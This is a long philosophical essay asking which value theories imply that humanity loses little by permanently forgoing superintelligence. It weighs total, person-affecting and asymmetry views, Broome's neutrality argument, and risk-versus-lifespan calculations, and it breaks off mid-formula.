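# Value theories on which forgoing superintelligence loses little or nothing

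## The charge that forgoing superintelligence wastes humanity's potential

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Humanity forgoes superintelligence if it survives and permanently chooses not to build it. A pause, even a very long one, does not count. What humanity would lose by that choice depends on one's axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, so people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about the loss.

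One well-known argument holds that humanity would lose almost everything by forgoing superintelligence. On this reasoning, the future could contain vastly more good lives than the past, but most of those lives depend on technology far beyond today's, which humanity would never reach if it permanently gave up superintelligence. Giving it up would therefore be a catastrophe comparable in scale to extinction. This argument, the curtailed-potential charge, grows out of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future are a main concern, or the main concern, of present choices. Its central texts are by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who wrote them at Oxford. Both write more about advanced technology in general than about superintelligence, so applying their work to superintelligence alone requires a further inference that is not always justified.

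### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) called a risk existential if a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second condition, an existential catastrophe can happen without anyone dying.

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes four ways humanity could fall short of its potential. He defines them in terms of technological maturity, a state in which humanity has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects. Bostrom calls the second outcome permanent stagnation. It can result from a collapse without recovery, an endless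 cycle of collapses, or plateauing, in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level, and stays far below maturity. Forgoing superintelligence fits plateauing, for which Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

The fit is good but not perfect. Bostrom lists superintelligent minds among the things a mature civilisation could build, alongside self-replicating space probes and redesigned human biology. But he adds in a note that such a civilisation need not use all these technologies, so long as it could develop them quickly. A humanity that could quickly build superintelligence but chose not to might therefore count as mature. Its restraint could then fall into the "flawed" class, where humanity has the means but fails to put them to good use. And a humanity that gave up superintelligence but kept advancing in medicine and space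 travel would not obviously have plateaued, unless those fields stall without superintelligence, which is an empirical question.

Bostrom also doubts that a plateau would last. He argues that the more time passes, the more likely humanity is to leave it, either by reaching maturity or by collapsing. Permanently forgoing superintelligence is therefore a strong assumption, but it is still worth making because the question is what would be lost if humanity managed it.

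Bostrom writes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. One could even be beneficial, for example by preventing a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. So even if forgoing superintelligence is permanent stagnation, we need a theory of value to conclude that it is terrible.

### Ord on potential and on technology

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says more simply that existential risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He describes losing that potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and says it can take the form of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. A peaceful and prosperous Earth without superintelligence does not appear to be any of these. Whether it counts as a loss of potential depends on what "potential" means.

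Ord deliberately leaves the meaning of "potential" partly open, for future work to settle. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes a footnote in which he considers the simplest reading, that the value of humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. On this reading, an existential catastrophe occurs when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one previously within reach. If that is right, permanently forgoing superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe exactly if the best future without it is worth only a small fraction of the best future with it. People with different value theories will disagree about whether it is.

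In the first chapter, Ord denies that he is arguing against technology, which he calls "essential for humanity to achieve its longterm potential". Without it, he says, the accumulated risk of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts would doom humanity, and humanity would never reach the highest flourishing it is capable of. Neither reason settles whether forgoing superintelligence would waste that potential. Deflecting an asteroid does not obviously require superintelligence. The point about flourishing is closer to the charge, but Ord makes it about technology as a whole, and his own picture of a long stay on Earth is hopeful, with roughly a billion habitable years, trillions of lives, and enough time to end disease, poverty and injustice.

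### The assumptions and the arithmetic

"Stagnation" counts as "almost total loss" on the total view, which holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, no matter who enjoys it or when. Bostrom acknowledges using a simplified version of this view. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life of given length and quality does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. People who hold person-affecting views reject this last assumption, since on those views failing to create happy people is no loss.

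Bostrom thinks the conclusion would survive somewhat weaker assumptions. In the 2003 paper, he allows that part of what is good, such as diversity, may have diminishing returns as the population grows, and that future goods may be discounted to some degree. He says the argument needs only some significant component of the good to keep adding up. This is a smaller concession than it looks, because the argument then depends entirely on that component.

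If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and sustains a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Bostrom then gives lower bounds for two larger futures, one in which biological humans spread through the reachable universe and one in which most minds run on computers.

| Future | Lives | Share that an Earthbound future keeps |
|---|---|---|
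| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ | All of it |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³² | One part in 10¹⁶ |
| Digital minds across the reachable universe | 10⁵² | One part in 10³⁶ |

A share of one part in 10³⁶ stays negligible under ordinary corrections. If every Earthbound life went a million times better than every digital one, the share would rise to one part in 10³⁰. Humans who settled the galaxies in their own bodies, without superintelligence, would still get only one part in 10²⁰ of the digital total, so more than half of the 36 orders of magnitude come from replacing brains with computers. Someone who doubts that software can have experiences worth counting has reason to drop that factor. The remaining loss would come entirely from forgoing space settlement, and it would still be enormous on the total view.

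### Why a long delay is cheap and renunciation is not

The same arithmetic seems to favour building superintelligence as fast as possible, and Bostrom's 2003 paper opens with figures that make this case look overwhelming. He assumes that each of the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, our neighbourhood of galaxies, could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. On these assumptions, about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost for every century in which nobody settles the supercluster, or 10²⁹ per second. Counting only biological humans, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

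But Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people can realistically cause lasts years or decades, so delay wastes only a tiny share of humanity's potential, all of which would be lost in an existential catastrophe. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

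Suppose the usable future lasts T years, with value spread roughly evenly over them. A delay of D years loses D/T of that value, and one percentage point of extra risk loses 1/100. The two losses are equal when D is T/100, which is 10 million years for a future of one billion years and more for a longer one. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from astronomy. As galaxies recede beyond reach, humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year, so waiting a century loses about one part in fifty million.

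Now let the delay grow until D equals T. The fraction lost is 1. This is why the total view is so patient about a pause and so hostile to a permanent refusal, and why evidence for the one attitude is no evidence against the other. It also means that someone who holds the total view and fears superintelligence has a better option than forgoing it, at least on paper, which is to wait for as many centuries as safety requires. (People now alive would not see the result. Bostrom noted in 2003 that counting only their interests pushes towards speed, a thought he worked into a model in 2026.)

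### Three futures and two kinds of loss

So far the comparison has been with the best case, and nobody can choose the best case. It helps to fix three futures and keep them apart:

- **E**, an Earthbound future without superintelligence, in which humanity survives for as long as the planet allows.
- **G**, a good future with superintelligence, in which humanity or its successors flourish on a cosmic scale.
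- **B**, a bad future with superintelligence, which might mean extinction, permanent loss of control, or something worse than extinction.

V(E), V(G) and V(B) are the values of E, G and B under a given axiology, where a future with no welfare has value zero. How much worse is E than the good future?

Loss against the good future = V(G) − V(E)

The loss as a share of what was possible is 1 − V(E)/V(G). On the total view with Bostrom's figures, this is 1 − 10⁻³⁶. The curtailed-potential charge gets its force from how close this share is to 1.

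A decision needs something else. Someone who builds superintelligence gets G with some probability p and B with probability 1 − p (ignoring middling results), so the loss to set against forgoing it is the expected value of that gamble minus the value of staying put:

Loss against the gamble = p × V(G) + (1 − p) × V(B) − V(E)

If this is negative, forgoing superintelligence is a gain, however large the loss compared with the good future. Forgoing it neither gains nor loses value when p equals (V(E) − V(B)) / (V(G) − V(B)).

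On the total view, whether the gamble is worth taking depends heavily on V(B). If the bad future is extinction, with value zero, the balance point is 10⁻³⁶, and building superintelligence is better than renouncing it at any probability of success a person could seriously propose. Many will take that as a reason to distrust the total view. But if the bad future contains as much misery as the good one contains happiness, the balance point rises to about one half. At a 40% chance of success, the gamble is worth −0.2 × V(G), and forgoing superintelligence is much better, even though it gives up practically all of the best case. Bostrom's remark about a catastrophe that prevents a worse one describes this situation.

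### Cremer and Kemp on the techno-utopian ideal

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the leading definitions of existential risk assume a particular ideal of the future before any calculation begins. They call this the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three commitments: transhumanism, which sees value in exploring forms of life beyond the human; total utilitarianism, which turns the total view into a rule for action; and a strong form of longtermism. In their most telling example, which is very close to E, humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war in the near future.

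Cremer and Kemp add that few people share the ideal. In one survey they cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians are a fraction of those. They concede that such figures do not show the ideal to be wrong, but they object to using it as the foundation for a field that speaks for humanity.

A defender of Bostrom could point out that he explicitly says a catastrophe in his sense need not be bad, and that how bad it is depends on the moral theory. I would not rely on this answer too heavily, because other passages count against it. He describes stagnation and the remaining non-extinction classes as of "comparable seriousness" to extinction. He also says that purely descriptive criteria pick out permanent stagnation, so a contented billion years on Earth counts as stagnation before anyone has asked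 whether it is a good future. Cremer and Kemp find it odd to equate that future with extinction, but the equation follows from the total view. Extinction forfeits 10⁵² lives and the Earthbound future forfeits 10⁵² minus 10¹⁶, which is smaller by only one part in 10³⁶. Their example therefore works best as an objection to the total view itself.

A better reply appeals to ignorance. Bostrom argues that our present understanding of value may well be confused, so humanity should preserve and improve its ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it. This does not require anyone to accept the techno-utopian ideal now. Cremer and Kemp raise a related objection to Ord, who wants humanity to reach safety first and then reflect at length on what its potential is. They say that nobody can tell which options are worth protecting without already making some value judgements, and that plausible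 good futures will often exclude one another. They allow that extinction is a special case, because it removes so many plausibly good options at once. The appeal to ignorance seems to me to survive in a modest form, but it supports keeping the choice open, which humanity could do by leaving superintelligence unbuilt for ten thousand years while remaining free to reconsider.

### Thorstad on how long the future would last

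The other criticism is that, even on the total view, a civilisation may not survive long enough to produce anything like 10⁵² lives. In the simplest model in the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century, roughly what some well-known estimates suggest for this century, the future is worth four centuries like the present, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

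Thorstad himself argues against the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. He finds that it does only if risk is high now and soon falls to a very low level, an assumption called the time of perils. For example, an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 160 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and later risk is 0.01% per century. If later risk is 1% per century, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of a century at either level of later risk. He considers arguments that growing wisdom, growing wealth or settling other planets will reduce risk that much, and finds none of them convincing.

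The same point applies to V(G). At a steady risk of 0.1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about one in 22,000, and the chance of lasting a billion is far below 10⁻³⁶. Such a risk would also shorten the Earthbound future, but the good future would lose more because so much of its value comes late. Bostrom estimates that a civilisation needs billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could ultimately use. The ratio of 10³⁶ therefore compares the potential values of the two futures, not their expected values.

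In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils. When Harris (2023) condensed the paper for an online forum in *Summary*, a commenter called Larks complained that this argument is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that a technologically mature civilisation could defend itself against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new inventions. But a third, titotal, pointed out that an AI which permanently halved a 20% risk would raise the value of the future only from 4v to 9v. *Extinction risk and longtermism* defends the argument more cautiously, suggesting that superintelligence may be a danger humanity passes through once, and that even a 5% or 10% chance that something secures long-term survival keeps the expected future very large. This reasoning seems right,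 since a small chance of very low risk outweighs a large chance of moderate risk in such an average, but the 5% or 10% is, by its proposer's own account, a subjective judgement.

This defence is uncomfortable for a humanity deciding whether to forgo superintelligence, because if only a benign superintelligence can bring risk down to a very low level, E is not a billion years long. At a remaining risk of 1% per century, it would last about ten thousand years on average, which would trouble many people who care nothing for digital minds or distant galaxies. But forgoing superintelligence also removes what Ord considers the largest source of existential risk in the next hundred years, according to Cremer and Kemp. The length of the Earthbound future depends on which effect is bigger, and Thorstad's models do not show which one is.

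## The person-affecting view and people who never exist

Almost all of the 10⁵² lives in the largest of Bostrom's futures would belong to people who will never exist if humanity forgoes superintelligence. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist are not deprived of anything, so on this view their absence is no loss, however many of them there could have been. Someone who accepts it can agree with all of Bostrom's figures about stars and computers and still reject the curtailed-potential charge.

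### Narveson on making happy people

The classic defence of this view is Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), a reply to critics who said that utilitarianism would oblige people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeded their misery. Narveson answered that the critics had misread the principle that everyone should be as happy as possible. On his reading, it means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, so it imposes no duties on behalf of people who do not exist.

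Narveson illustrated the mistake with a fable. The king of Fervia announces that the Fervians are about to become much happier, because a city of blissful Martians will soon join the kingdom. Average happiness in Fervia will rise, but nobody in the king's audience will be any happier. Narveson thought that a couple who have a happy child raise the general happiness in the same empty sense. Their relatives and neighbours may gain, and he counted those indirect effects, but the child is not happier than before, because there was no child before. He concluded that how many people one would like there to be is a matter of taste, and he denied that a universe with people in it is in itself morally better than one without. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) quotes his later slogan that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people".

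Applied to superintelligence, this view counts only the people who exist in both E and G, which means the eight billion or so now alive and perhaps some children born soon. A choice this large changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations the two futures have nobody in common. The loss is the total amount by which the shared people's lives would go better in G than in E. Even if G gave each of them as much good as a thousand ordinary lives, the total would be 8 × 10¹² lives' worth, about 39 orders of magnitude less than 10⁵². This good would come from wealth, medicine and above all longer life for people now living, which Bostrom tried to estimate in 2026.

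Narveson's argument also excludes the 10¹⁶ lives of the Earthbound future. If it is right, humanity loses little by forgoing superintelligence but gains nothing from the billion peaceful years it might have instead.

Narveson later softened the view. In *Population and Having Children Now*, written after he had abandoned utilitarianism, he asks whether the existence of people leading good lives is a good thing and answers "of course!" He still denies that creating people benefits them, since there is nobody to receive the benefit, and he holds that society may force people to have children, or forbid it, only where actual people would otherwise suffer. On this version, G may well contain more good than E, although humanity wrongs nobody by passing it up. This concession matters because the curtailed-potential charge is about lost value, which can be great even if humanity does nothing wrong.

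### From extinction to survival

Most of the philosophical work on unborn people concerns extinction. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She tests these reasons against contractualism, a theory on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She finds that only the last two count under this theory, because a person who never exists cannot reject anything and no individual can complain about the loss of civilisation in itself.

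The equivalence view of extinction leads to a similar result without relying on contractualism. On this view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. A plague that killed everyone would be the worst of all disasters because it would have the most victims, but the end of humanity would not be bad at all if everyone freely chose to have no children. On further-loss views, humanity's absence afterwards is an additional evil, whether because there would be no happy people or because there would be no art, science or moral agency.

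Forgoing superintelligence leaves humanity alive and requires no one to die, so most of the harms that the equivalence view counts disappear. The remaining complaints come from people whom superintelligence would have helped, such as a patient with a disease that human doctors never learn to cure. A contractualist has to weigh that patient's complaint against that of someone whom a failed superintelligence would kill, and the number of people who would never be born doesn't affect the comparison.

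Second, many people who believe in a further loss have less reason to object to forgoing superintelligence than to extinction. Humans in the Earthbound future still write poems, do science and act on moral reasons. Someone who thinks extinction terrible because it would remove the only moral agents in the universe can therefore think forgoing superintelligence acceptable. It would still mean losing the happy lives that would never be lived and whatever heights of experience or understanding only superintelligence could reach.

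Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the underlying premise that merely possible people cannot be harmed. If they are right, people who never exist could have complaints against a humanity that stayed on Earth, as well as against one that died out.

### The non-identity problem and the asymmetry

A simple person-affecting view goes wrong even in small cases. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed this with the non-identity problem, and Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, gives a clear version. A woman has decided to have a child. Depending on when she conceives, she will have either a moderately happy child or a different, very happy one, and she loses nothing by waiting. Nearly everyone thinks that she has a strong reason to choose the happier child. But having the other one seems to be worse for no one, since the moderately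 happy child has a good life and could not have had any other, and the very happy child never exists.

The problem is larger when a choice affects more people. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the eight billion people now alive but gives trillions of people much better lives, starting two centuries from now. Because the policy changes when people conceive, those trillions are different people from those who would have lived without it. On a simple person-affecting view, only the small loss to the living matters, so the policy is a mistake.

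The person-affecting view is awkward for anyone who wants to use it to defend an Earthbound future. It implies that the absence of the 10⁵² lives is not a loss. But it also rules out any complaint against a humanity that forgoes superintelligence and then leaves its distant descendants a barely tolerable planet, because those descendants would not have existed without the neglect.

The second difficulty is that most people think it wrong to create someone whose life will be full of uncompensated suffering, even though they see no duty to create someone who will be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. Narveson had already argued for it on the grounds that a duty to relieve suffering covers anyone who suffers, so a person can break it only if a sufferer exists. Parents who have a miserable child therefore break this duty, while a couple who have no child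 break no duty, because nobody exists who goes without the happiness they could have provided.

Frick tests several ways of building this asymmetry into a theory by restricting whose welfare counts:

- Presentism counts only people who exist now. It gives no reason against creating a miserable child, and by the same token it sees nothing wrong with a superintelligence that fills the far future with suffering.
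- Actualism counts everyone who ever actually lives. It captures the asymmetry, but it makes the rightness of an act depend on whether someone performs it. Suppose a person must create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. Whoever creates J acts wrongly, because only J's interests count and the alternative would not have hurt J. Whoever creates K acts wrongly for the matching reason.
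- Asymmetrical necessitarianism counts all suffering, but it counts happiness only for people who will exist whatever anyone does. It captures the asymmetry too, but in the case of the woman and the two children it sees no reason to choose the happier child.

Frick thinks these views share a mistake with the total view. Their defenders disagree about whose happiness we have reason to bring about, but don't ask whether happiness is the kind of thing we should bring about by creating people to have it. Justice matters, but nobody thinks we should create more people so that they can treat one another justly. Similarly, someone who promises to walk a neighbour's dog has a reason to walk it, and a reason not to promise if keeping the promise will be impossible, but nobody has a reason to make promises simply because they could keep them. Frick holds that welfare matters because people matter,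 so our reasons to make a person's life go well depend on that person existing.

It is harder to explain how there can still be a reason not to create a miserable person, who does not exist yet either. Frick answers that a parent has a reason to make the conditional "if I create a person, that person's life is at least worth living" true as a whole. The parent can do this by giving the child a decent life or by having no child. If a decent life is impossible, the only option is to have no child, so the parent has a reason not to create the child. If a decent life is possible, either option works, and neither is preferable for the child's sake. Frick also proposes a principle of selection, which gives anyone who is going to create someone a reason to choose the person whose life will go better. This leads to the expected answer about the woman and the two children without implying that she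 should have had a child at all.

On Frick's account, humanity has no reason to bring about G for the sake of the people in it, and a strong reason to avoid any version of B that contains miserable lives. If humanity builds superintelligence, it should aim for the best future it can get. Frick also argues that humanity's long-term survival matters, partly because humanity itself has final value. An Earthbound humanity can satisfy that concern.

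The account's weakest point is the step from "welfare matters because people matter" to "there is no reason to create happy people". *Against Conditional Beneficence* criticises the version in Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). It argues that he equivocates between two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to bring about states of affairs with reasons that concern people. One can care about happiness entirely for the sake of those who have it and still think that giving someone a happy existence does that person good. Frick himself discusses a principle of this kind, which counts coming into existence as a benefit, and on that principle all 10⁵² lives count again. He objects that reasons to benefit someone arise only once that person exists, but defenders of the principle deny this. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*,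 also criticise the account but consider it more plausible than its predecessors.

### Broome's argument with three futures

The philosopher John Broome calls neutrality about adding people our most common intuition and says he shares it. He also notes that ordinary practice relies heavily on it. When economists value safer roads, they count the people the roads save and ignore the far more numerous descendants those people will have. But Broome argues that the intuition cannot be true as a claim about which outcomes are better. His example involves five people, and it also applies to superintelligence.

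We can compare the Earthbound future E with two cosmic futures, a mediocre one, M, and the splendid one, G. To isolate the effect of adding people, we assume that everyone in E also exists in M and G with the same quality of life, and that M and G contain the same 10⁵² additional people.

| Future | People of the Earthbound future | Additional people |
|---|---|---|
| E | Good lives | None |
| M | The same good lives | 10⁵² mediocre lives, all worth living |
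| G | The same good lives | The same 10⁵² people, with splendid lives |

Suppose that adding people is neutral, and that "neutral" means that the outcome with them is exactly as good as the outcome without them. Then:

1. M differs from E only in its additional people, so M is exactly as good as E.
2. G also differs from E only in its additional people, so G is exactly as good as E.
3. Two things that are each exactly as good as a third are exactly as good as each other, so M is exactly as good as G.
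4. But M and G contain the same people, and G is better for 10⁵² of them and worse for nobody. So G is better than M.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. The fourth is hard to reject, especially for someone with person-affecting sympathies, since G is better than M for particular people.

Broome concludes that at most one level of welfare can be neutral. Adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. If the level is c, and the N additional people in G each have welfare w, then G is better than E by N × (w − c). With N at 10⁵², forgoing superintelligence is an astronomical loss if w is even slightly above c, and an astronomical gain if w is slightly below it. Broome does not claim to know where the level lies. He says that we are not yet clear whether adding to the population is good or bad, only that it can hardly fail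 to matter. His view therefore makes the stakes of forgoing superintelligence enormous without settling whether it would be a loss or a gain.

### Ways to keep neutrality

The best-known way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that "neither better nor worse" means "equally good". In an example Broome takes from Sartre, a student torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French may find neither choice better, even if one of them is slightly improved. If E is incomparable in this way with both G and M, G can still be better than M without contradiction. The charge also fails, because E is no longer worse than G.

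Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it cancels out real harms. M is not worse than E. Suppose that in a third outcome, H, the same people exist as in M, but everyone alive today dies twenty years earlier and in exchange the 10⁵² mediocre lives become splendid. On almost any view that allows trade-offs between people, the gain to so many outweighs the loss to eight billion, so H is better than M. H therefore cannot be worse than E, because if it were, E would also be better than M. Taking twenty years from every living person would surely make the world worse if nothing else changed, but the outcome is no longer worse when neutral additions come with it.

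Greediness can even imply that extinction is not worse than E. Suppose that a superintelligence kills everyone now alive and nobody comes after them. In a second future, the living die just as early, but later generations on Earth have lives far better than those in E, though still within the neutral range. This future only adds neutral lives to extinction, so it is not better than extinction. If its gains to later generations outweigh the early deaths, it is better than E. So E cannot be better than extinction either. Broome uses a similar argument about global warming, whose effects on population could neutralise the badness of all the deaths it causes, and he calls the conclusion absurd.

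Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends incomparability and argues that its greediness is acceptable. He explains incomparability by the permissibility of different preferences. On that reading, one reasonable person may prefer the Earthbound future and another the cosmic one, and neither makes a mistake. This would defeat the claim that forgoing superintelligence is a catastrophe. It gives little support to the claim that humanity *should* forgo it, because it also permits the preferences of people who would build it despite great harm to the living. Two futures are more often incomparable the more their populations differ in size, and few choices could involve a larger difference than this one.

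Frick avoids the problem in another way, by letting the comparison of two options depend on what else is available. Most theories assume that if one outcome is better than another, adding a third option cannot change that. Frick rejects a version of this principle, because on his account facts about which outcome is better derive from our reasons for choosing, and some of those reasons apply only if we are going to create someone. If humanity can choose only between E and M, either is acceptable. If G is also possible, M is ruled out, because anyone who is going to create those 10⁵² people has a reason to give them the better lives. E remains acceptable. Forgoing superintelligence is then permissible, and so is building it for a splendid future, but building it for a mediocre future when a splendid one was within reach is wrong. The drawback is that M can go from acceptable to wrong without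 anything in M changing. That seems tolerable to me in a theory of what to do, since discovering a better way of doing something often makes the old way negligent, but it is stranger in a theory of which outcomes are better.

A third possibility, which Broome mentions at the end of his paper, is to give up neutrality about value but keep neutrality about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child but do nothing wrong by staying childless. Humanity might likewise be entitled to ignore the value of the lives it never creates. This is close to Narveson's later position, and it does not reduce the loss.

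Nobody who builds superintelligence can be sure of getting G, and none of these replies settles what to do under uncertainty. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2023), Teruji Thomas looks for principles that would let a theory with the asymmetry deal plausibly with risk. Suppose a couple's child would have a 99% chance of a life worth +50 and a 1% chance of one worth −50. If only the possible misery counts, the expected value of having the child is −0.5, and since every child runs some such risk, nobody should ever have one. To avoid this conclusion, a theory must let the chance of happiness cancel the risk of misery without counting that chance as a reason to have children.

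The value of building superintelligence depends heavily on where this cancelling happens. Let the future people in G have a total welfare of +1 and those in B a total of −1, and let p be the probability of G. If happiness in one possible outcome can cancel misery in another, the interests of future people count against building superintelligence only when p is below one half, and count for nothing when it is above. If happiness can cancel misery only within the same outcome, future people's welfare contributes −(1 − p) to the value of building, which is −0.1 even at a 90% chance of success. That is one tenth of a cosmic future's worth of misery, which would outweigh anything that eight billion living people could gain. Under either rule, the happiness of future people cannot make building superintelligence something humanity ought to do for their sake. If the bad future is simply extinction,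 future people don't affect the choice, which then depends on what the living stand to gain and lose.

### What ordinary people think

Narveson, Broome and Frick all rely on the idea that most people believe in neutrality before they encounter philosophy. Early psychological experiments do not support this. In one by the economist Dean Spears, nearly three quarters of participants said that the happiness a possible person would have counts, by itself, in favour of creating that person. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that confounding factors make the study invalid. People asked about a happy child may well think of the pleasure the child would bring to others, which Narveson would also count.

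Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), ran nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought it was good, rather than neutral, to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They also thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. These results support a weaker asymmetry than Frick's, in which happy lives count for something but misery counts for more.

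In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 2,507 people, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students, to compare a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Participants who thought extinction was the worst outcome then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. On the total view, the second difference is far greater, because only extinction removes all future generations. In the basic version of one British experiment, 23% chose the second difference, and 47% did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them.

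Most participants therefore seemed to be thinking about the victims, much as the equivalence view recommends. But when the researchers told them that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a long future much better than the present, most did find extinction uniquely bad. This finding is the closest to the curtailed-potential charge, since it suggests that people can regard the loss of a wonderful future as a great loss even when nobody is left to suffer from it. However, the alternative to utopia in that experiment was extinction, not a billion ordinary years on Earth.

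## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of what living people would lose

A person-affecting view excludes the 10⁵² unborn people but still includes the eight billion people now alive. Nearly all of them will die within a century if nothing changes. If superintelligence could cure ageing, forgoing it would deprive them of most of the life they might have had. Particular people would suffer this loss, and that is the only kind of loss that matters on Narveson's early view.

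Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how much living people would lose if superintelligence were never built. He sets aside future generations, digital minds and other considerations he regards as exotic, and asks how long people now alive can expect to live, and how well. His opponents include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during a dangerous operation but is also at risk without it.

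### Never or now

In the simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence today or never does. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left, which is the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. A constant yearly risk m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, which here is about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

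(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version needs four symbols. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be positive weights for how good a year of life is before and after. Someone who forgoes superintelligence can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and someone who launches it can expect (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better when

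x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With equal quality, this gives a limit of 97% again. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%, so the result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. It also depends on superintelligence being the only way to get one. If ordinary medicine reached the same 1,400 years, m₀ would equal m₁, and no risk would be worth taking unless life after the launch was better. Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough from ordinary research or from more specialised AI could justify waiting much longer.

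For the three futures, V(E) is 40 years per living person, V(G) is 1,400 and V(B) is zero. The loss against the good future is 1,360 years per person, or about 10¹³ years in total. That equals 10¹¹ lives of 100 years each, which is 41 orders of magnitude below the total view's figure. On these assumptions, a person-affecting view makes the loss from forgoing superintelligence far smaller than the total view does, but each living person would still lose 97% of the years they could have had.

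### Earlier versions of the idea

Bostrom had the idea in 2003, when he considered in the fourth section of *Astronomical Waste* what someone who cares only about existing people should want from technology. If none of those people will live to see its greatest benefits, they would each lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease. But if some of them might live long enough to use the resources of the wider universe, they have an enormous stake in both humanity's survival and how fast technology advances.

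Gustafsson and Kosonen develop this into a general view in *Prudential Longtermism*. Prudential longtermism holds for a person if our influence on that person's expected well-being comes mainly from effects in the far future, which they take to begin in a hundred years. At the 0.13% yearly death rate of Americans aged 30, a person who didn't age would live about 770 more years on average. For someone who otherwise has 50 years left, an 8% chance of benefiting from anti-ageing treatment is therefore enough to put most of their expected years more than a century away. Far longer lives would require something like uploading, or copying a mind onto a computer. They conclude that prudential longtermists should be more willing than other longtermists to take existential risks with AI, because fast progress makes it more likely that life extension arrives in time.

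Their chapter also gives a reason to value very long lives less. On one view of survival, psychological continuity is what matters, and it fades as memories and character change. If each year's self keeps 99% of the previous year's psychology, and these fractions multiply, even an endless life is worth only 99 years to the person who begins it. In Bostrom's simple model, this fading has the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year, and lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 69%.

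### When waiting is possible

A choice between never and now leaves out the option of making superintelligence safer first. Bostrom adds it by letting the risk of catastrophe start at p₀ and fall by a fraction g each year. After t years the risk is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). A living person survives ordinary dangers until then with probability e^(−m₀t). If humanity launches at time t, the expected remaining life is

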